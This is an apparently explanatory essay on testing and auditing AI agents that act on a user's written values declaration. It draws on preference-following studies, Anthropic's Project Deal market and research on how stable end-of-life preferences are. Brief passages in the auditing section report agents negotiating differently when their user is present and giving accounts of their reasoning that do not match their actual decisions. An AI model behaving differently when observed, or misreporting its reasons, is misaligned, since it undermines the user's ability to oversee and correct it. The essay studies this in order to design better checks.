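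Studies of conversations also found a decline. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences? (2025)* introduced PrefEval, the benchmark that led OpenClaw to reword USER.md. After ten turns, models followed a preference less than 10% of the time unless the prompt reminded them of it. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested newer models, including GPT-5, with 100 invented users and histories of about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. They scored awareness of a preference separately from whether the advice fitted it, a distinction close to that between mentioning a value and deciding by it. Both scores fell as the history grew. At the same total length, they fell further when unrelated conversation came between the preference and the question.

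This comparison probably overstates the risk for a written declaration, because its users only hinted at their preferences through feedback spread over several conversations. In a separate comparison, models did better when the user had stated the preference directly, as a declaration does. The users were also synthetic, another model graded the answers, and each test ran once.

For stronger models such as GPT-5, adding one sentence that told the model to review the user's preferences helped about as much as more elaborate methods when the history was 142,000 tokens long. At 247,000 tokens, finding the relevant passages and placing them beside the question helped more. The translator could have her software insert her sentences about work and evenings before the agent answers a client. She could also start a new session for important decisions, so that a day of unrelated mail doesn't separate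 them from the page.

### A test with three versions of the page

The translator can test whether her agent bases its decisions on her page by running the same scenarios with the page, without it, and with a page that states the opposite values. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior (2025)* similarly gave shopping agents opposite profiles of the user, who was either on a tight budget or willing to pay more for a better product.

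1. She collects scenarios that she did not have in mind when writing the page. Each has a fixed set of possible actions, including "ask me" where that would be reasonable.
2. She chooses an action for every scenario before she sees any of the agent's decisions.
3. The agent decides each scenario three times, in separate sessions, with her page, no page and the opposite page. The sessions use the same model and settings, with no access to her real mail or payment card. The order of the options varies between scenarios, so that a preference for the top of the list doesn't look like a value.
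4. Someone else, or a simple program, compares the agent's actions with hers and ignores its explanations.

The opposite page should cover the same subjects at about the same length and describe a believable person:

> I take evening calls if they pay well, because my partner is home with the children then. I buy the cheapest thing that works and replace it when it breaks. I fly if it saves time.

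Some values can't usefully be reversed for this test. If the page included "Lie to clients about delays", the model might refuse because of its training, and the translator could mistake the refusal for a failure to read the page. She should keep her sentence about honesty the same in both versions.

For a scenario in which she would decline an evening job, the three decisions could form these patterns:

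| No page | Her page | Opposite page | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Decline | Accept | Her page changed the decision |
| Decline | Decline | Accept | The default already suited her, and the agent responds to the value |
| Accept | Accept | Accept | Neither page affects this decision |
| Accept | Decline | Decline | The agent reacts to any mention of evenings, whatever the page asks for |

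Comparing her page only with no page would make the second pattern look like a failure to respond. Gemini showed this pattern in Basu's experiment. Its rating did not change for patients who put quality of life first, but it rose by two points for those who wanted to live as long as possible. The fourth pattern is more dangerous because the agent appears to follow her until she changes her mind and edits the sentence.

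### What forty scenarios can establish

Suppose the agent matches 26 of her 40 answers without the page and 31 with it, as in the earlier example of gain, but this time the page corrects eight decisions and spoils three:

| | Match with her page | Miss with her page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match without it | 23 | 3 | 26 |
| Miss without it | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 31 | 9 | 40 |

A *sign test* shows how easily chance could produce this result. It ignores the 29 scenarios in which the page made no difference to the score and looks at the other 11. If the page did not help or harm overall, each of these would be equally likely to be a correction or a mistake, like 11 tosses of a coin. The chance of at least eight corrections is

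(165 + 55 + 11 + 1) / 2¹¹ = 232 / 2,048 = 0.113.

The numbers in brackets are how many ways there are to get 8, 9, 10 and 11 corrections. A two-sided test doubles the result, to about 0.23, because eight mistakes and three corrections would have been just as surprising. A useless page would produce a split at least this uneven almost a quarter of the time.

The page may still help, because 40 scenarios are too few to establish a gain of 12.5 points. If the page corrects 20% of decisions and introduces errors in 7.5%, she would need roughly 150 scenarios for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (p < 0.05). Running the same 40 scenarios five times would show how consistent the agent is, but she would still need more scenarios. Adding ten variations on the evening offer would not help much, because the agent would probably get most of them right or most of them wrong.

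Comparing her page with the opposite page on the same 40 scenarios can give a clearer result. Suppose the agent matches only 17 of her answers when it uses the opposite page. In 18 scenarios it matches her answer only with her page, and in four it does so only with the opposite page. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.004, which is strong evidence that the agent responds to the values on the page. This doesn't show that her page improves on the default, because an agent whose default already suits her could easily pass this comparison even if her page adds nothing.

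She should also repeat the run without a page. If four decisions change between two identical runs, some of the 11 differences in the table are probably noise. Because a client's offer will rarely arrive at the start of a fresh session, she can also repeat some scenarios after the agent has handled a long stretch of ordinary mail. If it declines the evening calls at the start of a session but accepts them after 200 messages, rewording the page may not help, and she should first try repeating the relevant sentence just before the agent decides.

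## Judging the results of a delegated run

A test scenario ends when the agent picks an option. In a real run, other people or their agents respond, the agent makes further choices, and the principal may see only the result. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) follows such a delegation from the first interview to the handover of goods. It is especially useful because Anthropic ran the same market four times.

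### Sixty-nine agents in a market

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each person's answers into a system prompt for their agent, the standing instructions given to a model before it starts work. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel. Once trading began, they never checked back with their owners, an arrangement Anthropic says it would not recommend in the real world.

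Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants judged the results of all four markets before they learned which one Anthropic would honour. Anthropic honoured one of the all-Opus markets, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then met to exchange the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

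### What the instructions did

Some participants wanted a friendly agent, and others wanted one that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". About 41% asked for aggressive bargaining, according to dgallitelli, a blogger who analysed the study's technical appendix. Anthropic compared this group's results with everyone else's. The 95% intervals below are approximate, calculated from the published estimates and p-values.

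| Outcome | Difference with aggressive instructions | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | +5.2 points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |
| Price paid as a buyer | +$0.56 | 0.78 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Price received as a seller | +$6.04 | 0.052 | $0 to +$12 |
| The same, after accounting for asking prices | +$0.95 | 0.28 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |

Most of the $6 difference seems to come from higher asking prices rather than tough bargaining. These sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference fell to about $1, which was not statistically significant. The exact size of the $1 effect is doubtful, because Anthropic describes the outcome as a share of the gap between asking and minimum price but gives the effect in dollars.

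The intervals are too wide to support Dgallitelli's conclusion that prompting was a placebo. They are consistent with an aggressive buyer saving $3 per item, which is more than the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus instead of Haiku. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books, gives better evidence on the effect of instructions. It re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model made more difference to the negotiations than the instructions did.

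The agents in the first experiment could follow instructions. An employee called Rowan asked for the voice of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept it up in listing after listing. In that voice, it advertised for a bike and told the whole market that it had up to $100 to spend. It then offered $55 for a folding bike priced at $75 and settled at $65. A buyer who announces his budget gives sellers a reason to hold out, and checking whether the agent sounds right would not reveal this mistake.

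These results fit the idea that concrete numbers guide an agent more than a general stance does. "Ask $40 and accept no less than $30" settles most of what a seller's agent has to decide, while "Negotiate hard" leaves the agent to choose its first offer, how quickly to concede and when to walk away. Its default tendencies may then determine all three. Even a stated price may leave some of these choices open. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers pushed the price to $65. A Haiku agent working from the same interview asked $40 and came down to $35.

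The experiment cannot prove that numbers work better, because Anthropic randomly assigned only the models, and participants chose their own prices and bargaining style. Someone selling a good bicycle asks for more than someone selling a mug, and gets more, regardless of the agent's instructions. People who want an aggressive agent may also own different things or overestimate their belongings' value.

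A fairer test would list the same item in four markets, with a stated price of $30 or $40, and with or without an instruction to bargain hard. The researchers would also have to count unsold items, since a higher price can raise the average sale but leave the owner with more unsold items and less money overall. Until someone runs that test, the translator's main reason to write numbers wherever she can is that she can check them. She can tell afterwards whether the agent followed "Open at 16 cents a word and accept nothing below 13", but not whether it followed "Be firm about rates".

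### What the participants noticed

In the mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. Across all four markets, Opus earned $2.68 more when it sold an item and paid $2.45 less when it bought one. The median price was $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an earlier study of bargaining between agents, also found that stronger models can get their users better deals.

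Participants nevertheless gave the two models' deals nearly the same average fairness rating, 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. A rating of 1 meant unfair to one party and 7 meant unfair to the other, so an average near 4 can come from balanced deals or from a mix of deals that were lopsided in opposite directions. Fairness ratings also don't measure how well the agent did, since a seller may consider $38 a fair price for a broken bike but would still have preferred $65.

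Anthropic also asked people to rank everything they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people had no preference for either model, the chance of at least 17 rankings in favour of Opus would be

46,295,513 / 2²⁸ = 0.172,

which a two-sided sign test doubles to 0.345. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

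That doesn't establish Anthropic's claim that people failed to notice the difference. The 95% interval for the share who preferred Opus runs from about 42% to 76%. With 28 people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant. If 61% of all users preferred the stronger model's results, a sample this size would detect it only about one time in six. The ranking does show that many people put the weaker agent's results first, so one person's verdict is weak evidence of how well the agent bargained.

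These participants also had an advantage over ordinary users because they saw four sets of results side by side. Someone who gets $35 for a ruby normally never learns that it could have sold for $65.

Some of the 11 may also have ranked correctly by their own standards, since prices measure success only for people who mainly wanted better prices. One participant, Mark, said in his interview that he was dealing with his coworkers and wanted them to think of him as nice, "not a haggler". An agent that pressed a colleague for another $3 would have raised his income but ignored his instructions.

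Outside this market, people also misjudge which agents represent them well. The experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) offered people two agents, one that learned from their choices and one that used their written instructions, and measured how often each matched the person's own choices. Most people (82%) delegated to an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those who picked the instruction-based agent believed on average that it did better when it did worse. Writing the instructions may create some of this confidence. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), in which people helped develop an agent to represent them in energy decisions, warns that taking part may lead people to trust the agent too much. In Ditto's trial, some pairs felt that the surrogate understood the patient better after a discussion, even though predictions were no more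 accurate.

### A preference without a fact

One participant arrived at the exchange to collect the snowboard his agent had chosen and found that it was the same model he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well, but it had no information about what he owned and no way to ask him.

The agent would have passed a test of whether he liked this snowboard. More detail about his love of snowboarding would have made the purchase even more likely. The agent didn't know what was in his cupboard, and facts like that change too often to keep on a page of values. The translator should let the agent look them up, for example in past orders, and add a rule for when it can't: "Before you buy something I'd need only one of, check whether I have it. If you can't tell, ask."

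In the book market, too, Anthropic found that the agents traded well on what they knew, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Random guessing would get 22 or 23.

### Auditing the run

Suppose the translator's agent has made 120 decisions in a month and she is happy with it. She should still audit its work. Ma and colleagues point out that a run scored as complete may have needed supervision that the score doesn't record, included further hidden actions, and left effects the user had to undo. She should note how long she spent supervising the agent and which of its actions she reversed. She should also mark bad choices separately from unauthorised ones. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) makes this distinction in its study of students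 using an agent. The snowboard was a bad choice by an agent that was allowed to buy it. If an agent accepts a good job without the permission it needed, she has to correct its authority, even though she likes the outcome.

Three further checks can tell her whether the decisions followed from her page.

#### Compare the outcome with a counterfactual run

A counterfactual run repeats the task with one thing changed, such as the model or the declaration. It starts from the requests and prices the agent actually encountered, unlike a test before deployment. If the agent negotiated €640 for a translation when it had the user's declaration, and gets €630 without it, the declaration probably had little effect on that fee.

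Each repeat adds at least another set of model charges, and one repeat is rarely enough. Project Deal's four markets produced 782 deals. By dgallitelli's figures, 364 of these came from the two mixed markets, which leaves 418 for the two all-Opus markets. Since the honoured market had 186, the other all-Opus market must have had 232, or 25% more. The two had the same people, goods, models and instructions, and differed only in whether the Slack channel was public. If Anthropic had changed the instructions in one of them, it could easily have attributed the 46 extra deals to the new wording.

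The translator also can't ask a real client to negotiate twice. She can save a shop's prices and let the agent shop again, but another model has to play the client, and it may give in more easily than the client did. If she was away during the original negotiation, she should also be away for the repeat, because her presence could change how the agent negotiates. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents negotiated differently when their user was present. Pooled over eight models, the difference was significant in five of seven bargaining games.

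#### Choose again without seeing what the agent chose

In blind re-choice, the translator repeats her test on withheld requests with a random sample of past decisions and the options available at the time. She again chooses before she sees what the agent did, because people tend to accept an agent's view. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

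This check costs her attention. At three minutes each, 20 decisions take an hour. A sample that small also misses rare mistakes. If two of the 120 decisions were serious errors, the chance that neither is in a random sample of 20 is

(100 × 99) / (120 × 119) = 0.69.

She should therefore review every decision she can't reverse and sample the rest. Suppose she checks all ten irreversible decisions and disagrees with four, then checks 20 of the other 110 and disagrees with one. Her best estimate for the month is 4 + 110 × (1/20) = 9.5 disagreements, or about 8% of the 120 decisions. Dividing five disagreements by 30 checks would give 17%, because she checked a larger share of the decisions she disagreed with most often.

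Blind re-choice has two weaknesses that a larger sample won't fix. The user may remember how a decision turned out, so she should skip cases whose result she knows. She can also choose only from the options the agent found, so if it overlooked the best hotel, she will agree with its choice of the second best.

#### Log the line behind each decision

The agent can record which sentence of the declaration it relied on, which facts it checked and which options it rejected. For the snowboard, an entry might have read "wants a snowboard; existing equipment not checked", and any reader could have spotted the gap. If an entry lists no sentence, the agent used its default lean. A sentence that doesn't appear in any entry may be unnecessary, or it may cover something that didn't come up that month.

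Logging takes her little effort, but it lengthens the agent's work and creates another file of private information. A bigger problem is that the agent writes the explanation itself. Basu's models reported considering the patient's values every time, even when their ratings stayed the same. *DelegationBench* (2026) found a related gap in every model it tested. The models stopped to ask the user less often while carrying out a task than they judged a question necessary when assessing proposed actions. The software should therefore record actions such as payments and messages directly, and use the agent's account only for the reasons.

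A user can check a reason the agent gives by deleting the cited sentence from her declaration and rerunning the decision several times. If the agent now chooses differently in most runs, the sentence probably mattered. If nothing changes, either the sentence had no effect or another sentence supports the same choice. She can find out which by deleting both sentences and rerunning the decision.

#### Which check catches which mistake

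Three cases from Project Deal show why she needs more than one of these checks. The third is hypothetical because nobody reported that Mark's agent haggled.

| Mistake | Counterfactual run | Blind re-choice | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a snowboard its owner already has | Misses it if every run lacks the same fact | Catches it | Catches it if the agent lists what it checked |
| Selling a ruby for $35 that could fetch $65 | Catches it if the other run uses a better model | Misses it, because the higher offer isn't among the options | Shows only a low asking price |
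| Haggling with Mark's colleagues | May count the higher price as a success | Catches it if he sees the messages | Catches it if the entry cites no instruction to haggle |

In an ordinary month, the translator can leave the log running, review the irreversible decisions and spend an hour on the random sample. Counterfactual runs are worth the effort mainly for negotiations, where a poor result can look reasonable to someone who hasn't seen the alternative.

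## Revising the declaration and settling conflicts with present wishes

In March, the translator disagrees with one in twenty of the decisions she samples. By September she disagrees with one in eight, although she has changed neither the model nor her declaration. The agent may be getting harder requests, or she may no longer want what she wanted in March. Medical researchers have asked thousands of patients the same questions again after weeks, months or years, but the researchers disagree about how much people change.

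### How often patients change their answers

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies with 5,711 patients. Patients in each study gave their preferences at least twice about treatments such as resuscitation, where they wanted to die, or the overall goal of their care. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their answer at least once. The review concludes that planning should prepare patients and families to make decisions as they arise, and should rely less on wishes recorded in advance.

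An earlier review, *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014), had more reassuring results. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it.

The most reassuring figures come from a Dutch study, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), which followed 5,726 people with advance directives over six years. They were members of two associations, one that campaigns for a self-chosen end of life and a Christian one that opposes actively ending life. In four questionnaires, 18 months apart, the researchers asked members who had been through an event such as an illness, a death or a birth whether their views had changed. Each time, 97% to 98% said their views were the same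 or had become stronger.

This probably overstates stability, as the researchers acknowledge, because they asked people whether they had changed instead of comparing their answers. Someone whose views shifted without their noticing would report no change. In 2007, 22 members of the first association who had been through an event said their views had changed, but 198 had altered their directive or written a new one. Some of the 198 may only have replaced an old form with one of the association's new versions, and others may have stated an unchanged view more precisely.

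In *Same, same, but different*, Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021) asked 52 Swedish adults, most of them retired and in good health, to choose the ten things that would matter most to them at the end of life. Participants chose from 37 cards, such as "To be free of pain", and could also write their own. When they chose again 5.5 to 12 months later, the median participant kept 60% of the first selection. Someone who drew ten of the 37 cards at random each time would keep about 27% on average. The choices were clearly not random, but a typical participant still replaced four of ten priorities within a year.

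### What counts as a change

These studies' results differ partly because they measure stability differently. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any point in a study, and used the highest figure when a study reported several. Auriemma and colleagues combined studies that counted stable people with studies that counted stable preferences. If people answer ten questions and each answer has an independent 5% chance of changing, about 95% of answers stay the same, but about 40% of people change at least one.

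Repeated interviews have the same effect. Suppose researchers reassess patients six times, and each answer has an independent 15% chance of differing from the patient's first. The chance that all six match is 0.85⁶, or about 0.38, so about 62% of patients change their answer at least once. Yet a doctor who relied on the first answer at any one reassessment would be wrong about only 15% of patients.

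A real study came close to this example. In *Instability in End-of-Life Care Preference Among Heart Failure Patients*, Malhotra, Hu and colleagues (2020) interviewed 200 patients in Singapore every four months for up to two years, which allows six reassessments. 64% changed their preferred type of care at least once, and the changes went in both directions. If every patient had completed all the interviews, a 16% chance of changing at each reassessment would produce that figure. The analysis included patients with as few as two interviews, so the true chance was probably higher.

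In *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019) asked 104 patients to choose between living as long as possible and being as comfortable as possible. The share who had switched at least once rose from 19% after one month to 32% by the end of the study, which followed patients for up to three months. One patient switched every month.

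The arithmetic also helps explain why Murali and colleagues found more change in studies with more assessments. Among the 15 studies they rated as good, each extra assessment went with a 7-percentage-point rise in the share of patients who changed (95% interval 2 to 12). In the 15% example, going from one reassessment to six raises that share from 15% to 62%, or about 9 points for each one added. More interviews would therefore find more change even if patients were no more changeable than the studies with two interviews suggest.

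The share of people who ever changed doesn't show how often an old document would be wrong. That also depends on whether the changes last:

| What happens over six reassessments | Changed at least once | Differ from their first answer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer has an independent 15% chance of differing from the first | 62% | 15% |
| 15% of people switch for good before the first reassessment, and nobody else changes | 15% | 15% |
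| Before each reassessment, 15% of those who still hold their first answer switch for good | 62% | 62% |

Anyone relying on a declaration needs the table's last column. Most people in the first row are better off leaving their declarations unchanged, while most declarations in the third row are out of date.

### Whether values outlast instructions

Murali and colleagues report that patients changed their general goals as often as their preferences about particular treatments, and that neither is inherently more stable. This does not support the hope that written values might need less revision than instructions, for example because the translator is less likely to change her mind about her children than about six-hour train journeys.

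The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The review's regression did not compare goals with preferences, and the review reports no other test of the difference. Some studies also measured goals as Jabbarian and colleagues did, by making patients choose between a longer life and more comfort, a general trade-off that leaves out most of what a person values. Research on broad goals is also scarce. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) found 48 measurements of preferences across 39 studies. Only four of those measurements concerned general goals, while 26 concerned treatments.

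*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* suggests a different dividing line, between rating goals and choosing the most important one. Frail older patients rated six goals up to three times over six months, and each time also named the most important. Depending on the goal, 61% to 86% of patients gave stable ratings. But the top goal changed at 66% of opportunities, and 82% of patients changed it at least once. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the researchers counted a rating as stable even if it moved by one point on a five-point scale. Several patients also struggled to pick one goal from several that mattered to them, and a small change can alter a choice between goals of similar importance.

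The translator's agent has to decide such conflicts, and in Howard's Canadian survey, patients' ratings were a poor guide to what they chose. If both results carry over, ratings are the most durable part of a person's values but the least helpful for deciding, and the order of priority that would settle a decision is less durable.

People's reasons may last longer than their priorities. One Swedish participant worried about pain at both interviews but put it on the list only at the second. At the first, the participant had trusted a doctor to deal with it. Eneslätt and colleagues concluded that participants' reasoning was more stable than their choice of cards, based on a close reading of 12 people's interviews, not a measured rate. It is also easier to find a common theme in two conversations than to match two sets of cards.

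A person's reason can stay the same without settling a particular decision. The Lien Centre for Palliative Care in Singapore describes a study of 26 people caring for a relative with severe dementia. Twenty said the overall goal was not to extend life, yet 16 of them wanted intravenous antibiotics for a life-threatening infection, and nine wanted resuscitation. They were deciding for someone else, which may have made it harder to refuse treatment.

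The translator should keep her reasons in the declaration and expect to revise the amounts. Her reason "I don't want recordings of my children on a company's computers" may hold for years, but the amount in "I'll pay up to €120 more" depends on her income, on prices and on how she felt the day she was asked, so she should put a date beside it.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

A different answer in September may reflect a lasting change, a passing mood or a slip. Murali and colleagues mention a study in which researchers asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotions. The Lien Centre compares planning for the end of life to buying groceries while hungry, when people buy too much because it is hard to imagine not being hungry. Psychologists call this *projection bias*, the tendency to assume that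 present feelings will last.

The translator can estimate how much of her own inconsistency is noise by answering the same scenarios three times: once at the start, again a few days later, and again after six months. Her views are unlikely to change in a few days, so disagreements between the first two rounds are mostly noise. Let *d*₀ be the share of two-option scenarios on which those rounds disagree, *d*₁ the share on which the first and last rounds disagree, and *t* the share on which her view has really changed. If slips are independent of real changes, then

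*d*₁ = (1 − *t*)*d*₀ + *t*(1 − *d*₀).

The first term covers unchanged views that look different because of a slip. The second covers changed views that no slip has hidden. Rearranging gives

*t* = (*d*₁ − *d*₀) / (1 − 2*d*₀).

Suppose she answers 40 scenarios, then answers four differently when asked again after a few days and eight differently after six months. Then *t* = (0.20 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125, or about five real changes. With so few scenarios, a gap of four disagreements could easily be chance. She may also remember some of her first answers after a few days, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

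The eight scenarios are more useful than the estimate because they show her which sentences to reconsider. If she edits her page as soon as an answer changes, she may replace a considered view with a slip. She should answer those eight again a week later and edit only where she gives the new answer again. If 10% of answers differ between rounds, she slips on about 5% of answers in each round, so the chance of slipping twice on the same question is about 0.25%. If the original answer was the slip, the edit corrects it. A bereavement or the loss of a big client can affect her answers for longer than a week, so after one she should leave a longer gap before making the change permanent.

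### When to review

Robinson and colleagues found that current evidence does not show how often people should review their plans. One reason to review them on a schedule is that people's preferences change over time. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a summary on a US government site, describes a study in which older adults judged whether conditions such as coma or uncontrolled pain would be worse than death. Their judgments were less stable when the interviews were further apart. Murali and colleagues, however, found no link between a study's length and the share of patients whose preferences changed, but they compared only 15 studies, which asked different questions of different patients.

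Other evidence favours reviewing a declaration after events such as a hospital stay. According to Murali and colleagues, changes in health, emotional state and understanding of prognosis are the main influences on patients' preferences. Malhotra (2021) found that cancer patients who had been in hospital in the past six months were more likely to switch their preferred place of death to home. In Jabbarian's study, 29% of patients who did not describe themselves as terminally ill changed their preference within a month, compared with 13% of those who did.

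But events are an unreliable signal. Nine studies in Auriemma's review looked at changes in health, and together they showed no consistent relationship with changes in preference. In the Dutch cohort, the death of a loved one was the only event still associated with altering a directive after adjustment for other factors, and it raised the odds by only about 30%. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* offers a plausible explanation. A bad hospital stay often confirmed patients' existing wish to stay out of hospital. Preferences tended to shift when patients came to see their health differently, for example when they realised they would not regain their independence.

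It makes sense for the translator to review a sentence in her declaration when something contradicts an assumption behind it. Her rule about evenings assumes that her children are home and awake then. If the older one joins a football team that trains on Tuesdays, she should review that rule, but changing banks probably won't affect anything in the declaration. If she knows when an assumption will stop being true, she can write that into the rule: "No work after 18:00 on weekdays until the younger one starts secondary school." The agent can flag an event it notices in her calendar, but she should decide whether and how to change the declaration.

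Regular reviews let her catch gradual changes in her views that no particular event would bring to her attention. Suppose her views on 10% of the agent's decisions change steadily over six months. If she reviews the declaration every six months and corrects it fully, an average of 5% of decisions will be out of date at any time, or six a month if the agent makes 120. Quarterly reviews would halve this to three, so two extra reviews a year would prevent about 36 outdated decisions. That is worth two hours of her time if the decisions concern clients, but perhaps not if they concern small purchases such as a kettle.

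The medical findings apply only loosely to this kind of delegation. Seriously ill patients answer questions about conditions they have never experienced, and their health and prospects may change within weeks. The translator has booked hundreds of trips and knows how she feels about missed connections, so her answers may be steadier. Yet Auriemma and colleagues found that seriously ill patients had more stable preferences than older adults without serious illness, possibly because they had thought harder about a decision they faced. The closest figure for everyday questions comes from Park's survey participants, who repeated 79.5% of their answers after two weeks. None of these studies tracked people's instructions to an agent, so the translator's own three rounds of answers are a better guide to her schedule.

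### Earlier wishes against present ones

Reviewing the declaration does not help when a principal asks for something today that it forbids. Philosophers have debated a harder version of this conflict, in which the person can no longer reconsider what they wrote.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses the conflict between earlier instructions and present wishes through the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She seemed happy and enjoyed her paintings, her sandwiches and a mystery novel, though she didn't appear to follow the plot. Dworkin asks us to suppose that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics could cure.

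Dworkin argues that respecting Margo's autonomy means following the document. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as the pleasure of eating a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Some people would think years of dementia a bad ending to their lives even if they enjoyed them. For Dworkin, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions. Margo can still want things, but she can no longer form or revise a view of her life as a whole. Her earlier decision keeps its authority because she has made no later decision of the same kind.

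The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people guide their lives by an overall plan, since many take things as they come and may care more about future experiences than about a coherent story. People who sign directives may also know little about life with dementia. Volhard's experiment, in which the films changed women's willingness to accept treatment, supports this point. If Margo's directive was a mistake, she can no longer correct it. Dresser also suggests that so much psychological change may leave a different person, whom the signer had no special right to bind. Even if Margo is the same person, Dresser thinks the state may protect her interest in a life she enjoys.

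The dispute is about whether someone who can no longer hold convictions can still have interests that outweigh the ones they used to hold. It gives little support to letting a declaration override an author who is still competent. In another of Dworkin's examples, a Jehovah's Witness signs a refusal of blood transfusions that is meant to hold even if he later begs for one. If he does beg while still competent, Dworkin does not think that respect for his autonomy requires doctors to ignore the plea. Both philosophers would therefore normally let the translator overrule her own declaration.

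### Binding oneself in advance

Some psychiatric patients ask in advance to be overruled. Someone with bipolar disorder may know from earlier episodes that she will feel wonderful, refuse treatment and seriously damage her life before anyone can help her. A *self-binding directive*, also called a Ulysses contract, instructs clinicians to treat her in that state even if she objects. The second name refers to the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* notes that people who write such an instruction recognise that they will probably refuse the treatment when the time comes.

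According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study from Germany, these directives differ from ordinary psychiatric directives in that a member of the treatment team signs them as well as the patient, and the patient can't revoke them in the circumstances they were written for. Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023), while German law has no explicit provision for them.

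The case for self-binding directives is stronger than the case for holding Margo to her document. The patient has been through the situation before, so she is not guessing what it will be like. She also expects to recover, and can then say whether the clinicians were right and change the directive if they were not. The main worry, according to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, is how clinicians can be sure that her capacity to decide is really impaired. The directive is meant to let them step in early in an episode, when she may only seem cheerful and short of sleep. If they wait until they are certain, the directive loses much of its value, but if they act sooner, they may force treatment on someone who has simply changed her mind.

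Evidence on whether the binding clause works is scarce. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) cites systematic reviews in which written statements of patients' wishes reduced detentions by up to 25%. That figure is for advance statements in general, so it doesn't show what a patient gains by giving up the right to refuse.

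### A spending cap and a request to exceed it

The translator has capped her agent's spending at €300 a month. By the 20th it has spent €260. At 23:15 she sees a coat in a sale and tells the agent to buy it for €180.

Suppose a tired user asks her agent to buy a coat that would exceed the cap in her declaration, "No more than €300 a month." If she set the cap to stop the agent from spending too much on its own, her request doesn't conflict with it, and the agent should buy the coat. If she set it because she spends too much when she is tired, this is the kind of request she wanted the agent to resist. The wording fits both purposes, so she has to write down which one she means.

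If the cap is meant to restrain her, she could choose among three rules. The first is that the agent follows her latest request. This respects her as a competent adult, but the cap then restrains her only as long as she doesn't ask. It also doesn't protect her from someone else who gets hold of her phone. The second is that the agent follows the declaration until the end of the month. This prevents it from buying the coat, but also from replacing a broken washing machine, which she may not have thought of when she set the cap. The third is that the agent waits a day and asks her again.

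The costs of the three rules can be compared. Let *r* be the chance that she would regret the purchase and *L* the loss if she makes it anyway. If she would not regret it, a refusal costs her *B* and a delay costs her *D*. Let *f* be the share of regrettable requests that she drops during the wait. The expected losses are:

- latest request wins: *rL*
- declaration wins: (1 − *r*)*B*
- waiting period: *r*(1 − *f*)*L* + (1 − *r*)*D*

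The following figures are invented, with *f* = 0.7 throughout. The last row imagines a different principal, who has lost money on betting before.

| Request | *r* | *L* | *B* | *D* | Latest request wins | Declaration wins | Wait a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat in a late-night sale | 50% | €100 | €80 | €5 | €50 | €40 | €17.50 |
| New washing machine | 5% | €100 | €200 | €30 | €5 | €190 | €30 |
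| Deposit at a betting site | 90% | €400 | €20 | €5 | €360 | €2 | €108.50 |

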